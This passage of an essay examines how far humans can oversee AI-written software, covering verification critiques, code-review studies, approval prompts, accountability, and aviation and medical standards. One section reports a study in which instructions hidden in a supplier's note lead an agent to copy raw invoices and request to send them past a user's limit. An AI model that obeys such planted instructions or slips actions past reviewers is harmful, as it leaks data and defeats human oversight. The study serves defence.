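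Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He maintains a widely used testing library and favours using AI to write verified software, but he estimated that a related proposal, for DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans, would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

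Another critic, Andrew Dickson, argued that any proof would apply to a severely simplified picture of the world, and that even such a proof would need detailed data about the starting conditions. He pointed out that engineers had verified the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software, but that this verification guaranteed nothing about the landing.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson and concedes that no model is a perfect copy, but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a system safe. Similarly, scientists could check whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if so, without simulating a human body. This rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

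While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the model and hands control to a simpler, safer program when the two diverge. The response also limits the proposal to fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids, and excludes chatbots.

The zoo turnstile's assumption that two pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart does not predict when visitors will push, so it is a sound but inexact model in this sense, until the damper wears out. A monitor could then detect a push after 510 milliseconds and start locking the turnstile immediately after each paid entry. That would be a good repair for a zoo, although one visitor would already have got in free. The response therefore deals better with the complaint that models must be exact than with Hatfield-Dodds's question of why anyone should believe the 760 milliseconds. Someone who understands dampers has to vouch for that number.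 The response itself warns against fully automating world modelling, because people would inherit any mistakes or deliberate deception by the AI, and calls for models that human experts can audit.

### How much people can review

Most software teams have no such model, so they rely on colleagues to review each change before it joins the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this practice among 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, at a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured success by the number of accepted changes, which roughly doubled per developer. Total changes rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

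| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This is also some of the best evidence for leaving the judgement to AI. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that nothing got worse, because their measures miss incidents and code that has become hard to maintain. An AI reviewer working from the same request as the AI author may also misread it in the same way, and developers reverse a change only after somebody notices the problem.

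*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 per cent of 33,596 AI-written changes in public GitHub projects received no review, and that only AI reviewed most of the rest. But the paper's counts imply that, in projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people reviewed the two at similar rates, about 30 per cent and 31 per cent. Their comments did differ. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with 2 per cent on human-written changes.

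*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share of changes reviewed by people fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Heavy automation therefore seems to affect human review more than AI authorship itself does.

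### Whether an approval is informed

A count of reviews does not measure whether the reviewers understood the changes. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review". Among survey respondents who compared their work with the time before AI, 47 per cent said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19 per cent said it had become less common. Similarly, 49 per cent said that code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, and 26 per cent said this happened less often.

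In the same survey, most respondents said they now concentrate on design and purpose, and 78 per cent of those asked thought AI had improved their reviews. But developers who used AI for reviewing did not find it easier to keep up.

People may be unable to explain a change to their own program because they never had to understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent summarized its edits and let them accept or reject each one. Students who pasted in the task and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an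 old model. A newer model might write clearer code, but students would still have to read it to understand it.

Agents also ask permission to run commands or send files, and these actions may leave no trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who did not.

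Part of the trouble is that an approval prompt may not show why a request is forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request is forbidden only because of what the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

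Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers a series of safe and unsafe requests, with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

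Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than they would be at work, and even with the best display they approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones. That display also took twice as long to read as the short prompt, and reviewers are short of time. Still, the design suggests a sensible division of labour, in which a program that does not rely on the agent's own account assembles the facts and a person decides whether the result is acceptable.

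### Accepting responsibility for release

If people approve changes they have not understood, their approval adds little, and a company might as well let an AI decide what to release. Some companies are close to doing this. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A careful AI reviewer that reads every line could well be safer than a tired person who approves code without reading it.

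An AI can't pay compensation, lose a licence or go to prison, so when its decision hurts someone, the victim bears the loss unless a person or company has agreed to answer for it. The case for keeping a person therefore holds even if models become better reviewers than people. Debian, which produces a version of Linux, and the security organization OWASP both require human review of every change. Debian does so partly because it wants a human to be responsible.

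Reviewers seem to feel the same need. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who valued clear statements of who owned an AI-written change and relied more on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found reviewers less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed, though the way the survey asked its questions probably exaggerated that difference.

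A person can accept responsibility for changes without reading every one. A factory owner answers for products that nobody inspected individually. Similarly, a company could let agents release changes to a shop's website within limits it sets, and pay for the mistakes. For this to prevent harm and not just assign blame, someone at the company must be able to find out that something is going wrong and stop it.

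### Where one failure can kill

That arrangement works only if the company can safely learn from mistakes. A zoo can let a few visitors in free before it finds out that a damper has worn out, but an airline cannot wait for an accident to learn that reverse thrust may fail on a wet runway.

Testing in advance can't always replace that experience. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even this is generous. If failures occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

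*e*^(−λ*n*)

With λ at one in a million and *n* at a million, this is *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so a car with that failure rate would pass the test more than a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes a test of three million miles. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual limit is about one failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. The result would also apply only to the version tested, and an agent can change a program many times a day.

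Safety rules govern how engineers develop software as well as how it performs in tests. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, is stricter the worse a failure would be. For more critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests never run. If there is any, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. When the design adds a requirement that no higher-level one covers, like the depth limit on Swartout and Balzer's stack, developers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

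IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, requires developers to link system requirements, software requirements and tests. For dangerous software, they must also trace each hazard to the part that could cause it and the measure that controls it.

These rules would expose many features that an agent added without being asked. They might not have prevented the Warsaw accident, because "wheels turning" was the requirement, and code that implemented it would have traced back to it perfectly. An agent can also generate the links between requirements and code as easily as the code itself, so a person has to check that the links are correct.

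Developers still have these duties when they use an agent. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) explains that space and aviation rules require full traceability for whatever an unqualified AI tool generates. A tool is unqualified if nobody has formally shown that it is reliable enough to use without checking its output. *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared*, by Innolitics, likewise advises manufacturers that AI-written code must meet IEC 62304, and calls code that no human has read "dark code". Both sources come from companies that sell services in this field, but their reading of the rules is the natural one.

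By late 2026, regulators were focusing on AI inside products and had given little specific guidance on conventional code written by AI. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), consulted until August on guidance for AI in aviation, including systems that may operate with no human user present. At a conference in September, EASA warned that learned behaviour may not fit the usual method of breaking requirements into smaller ones. This is a difficulty with neural networks, but engineers can still trace conventional code to its requirements even if an agent wrote it.

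In August the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asked for views on devices that contain generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes rating risk partly by how independently a function acts. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Such a standard could eventually let manufacturers rely on some AI tools with less checking. For now, a manufacturer has to produce the same evidence for an insulin pump whether an AI agent or an engineer wrote its code.
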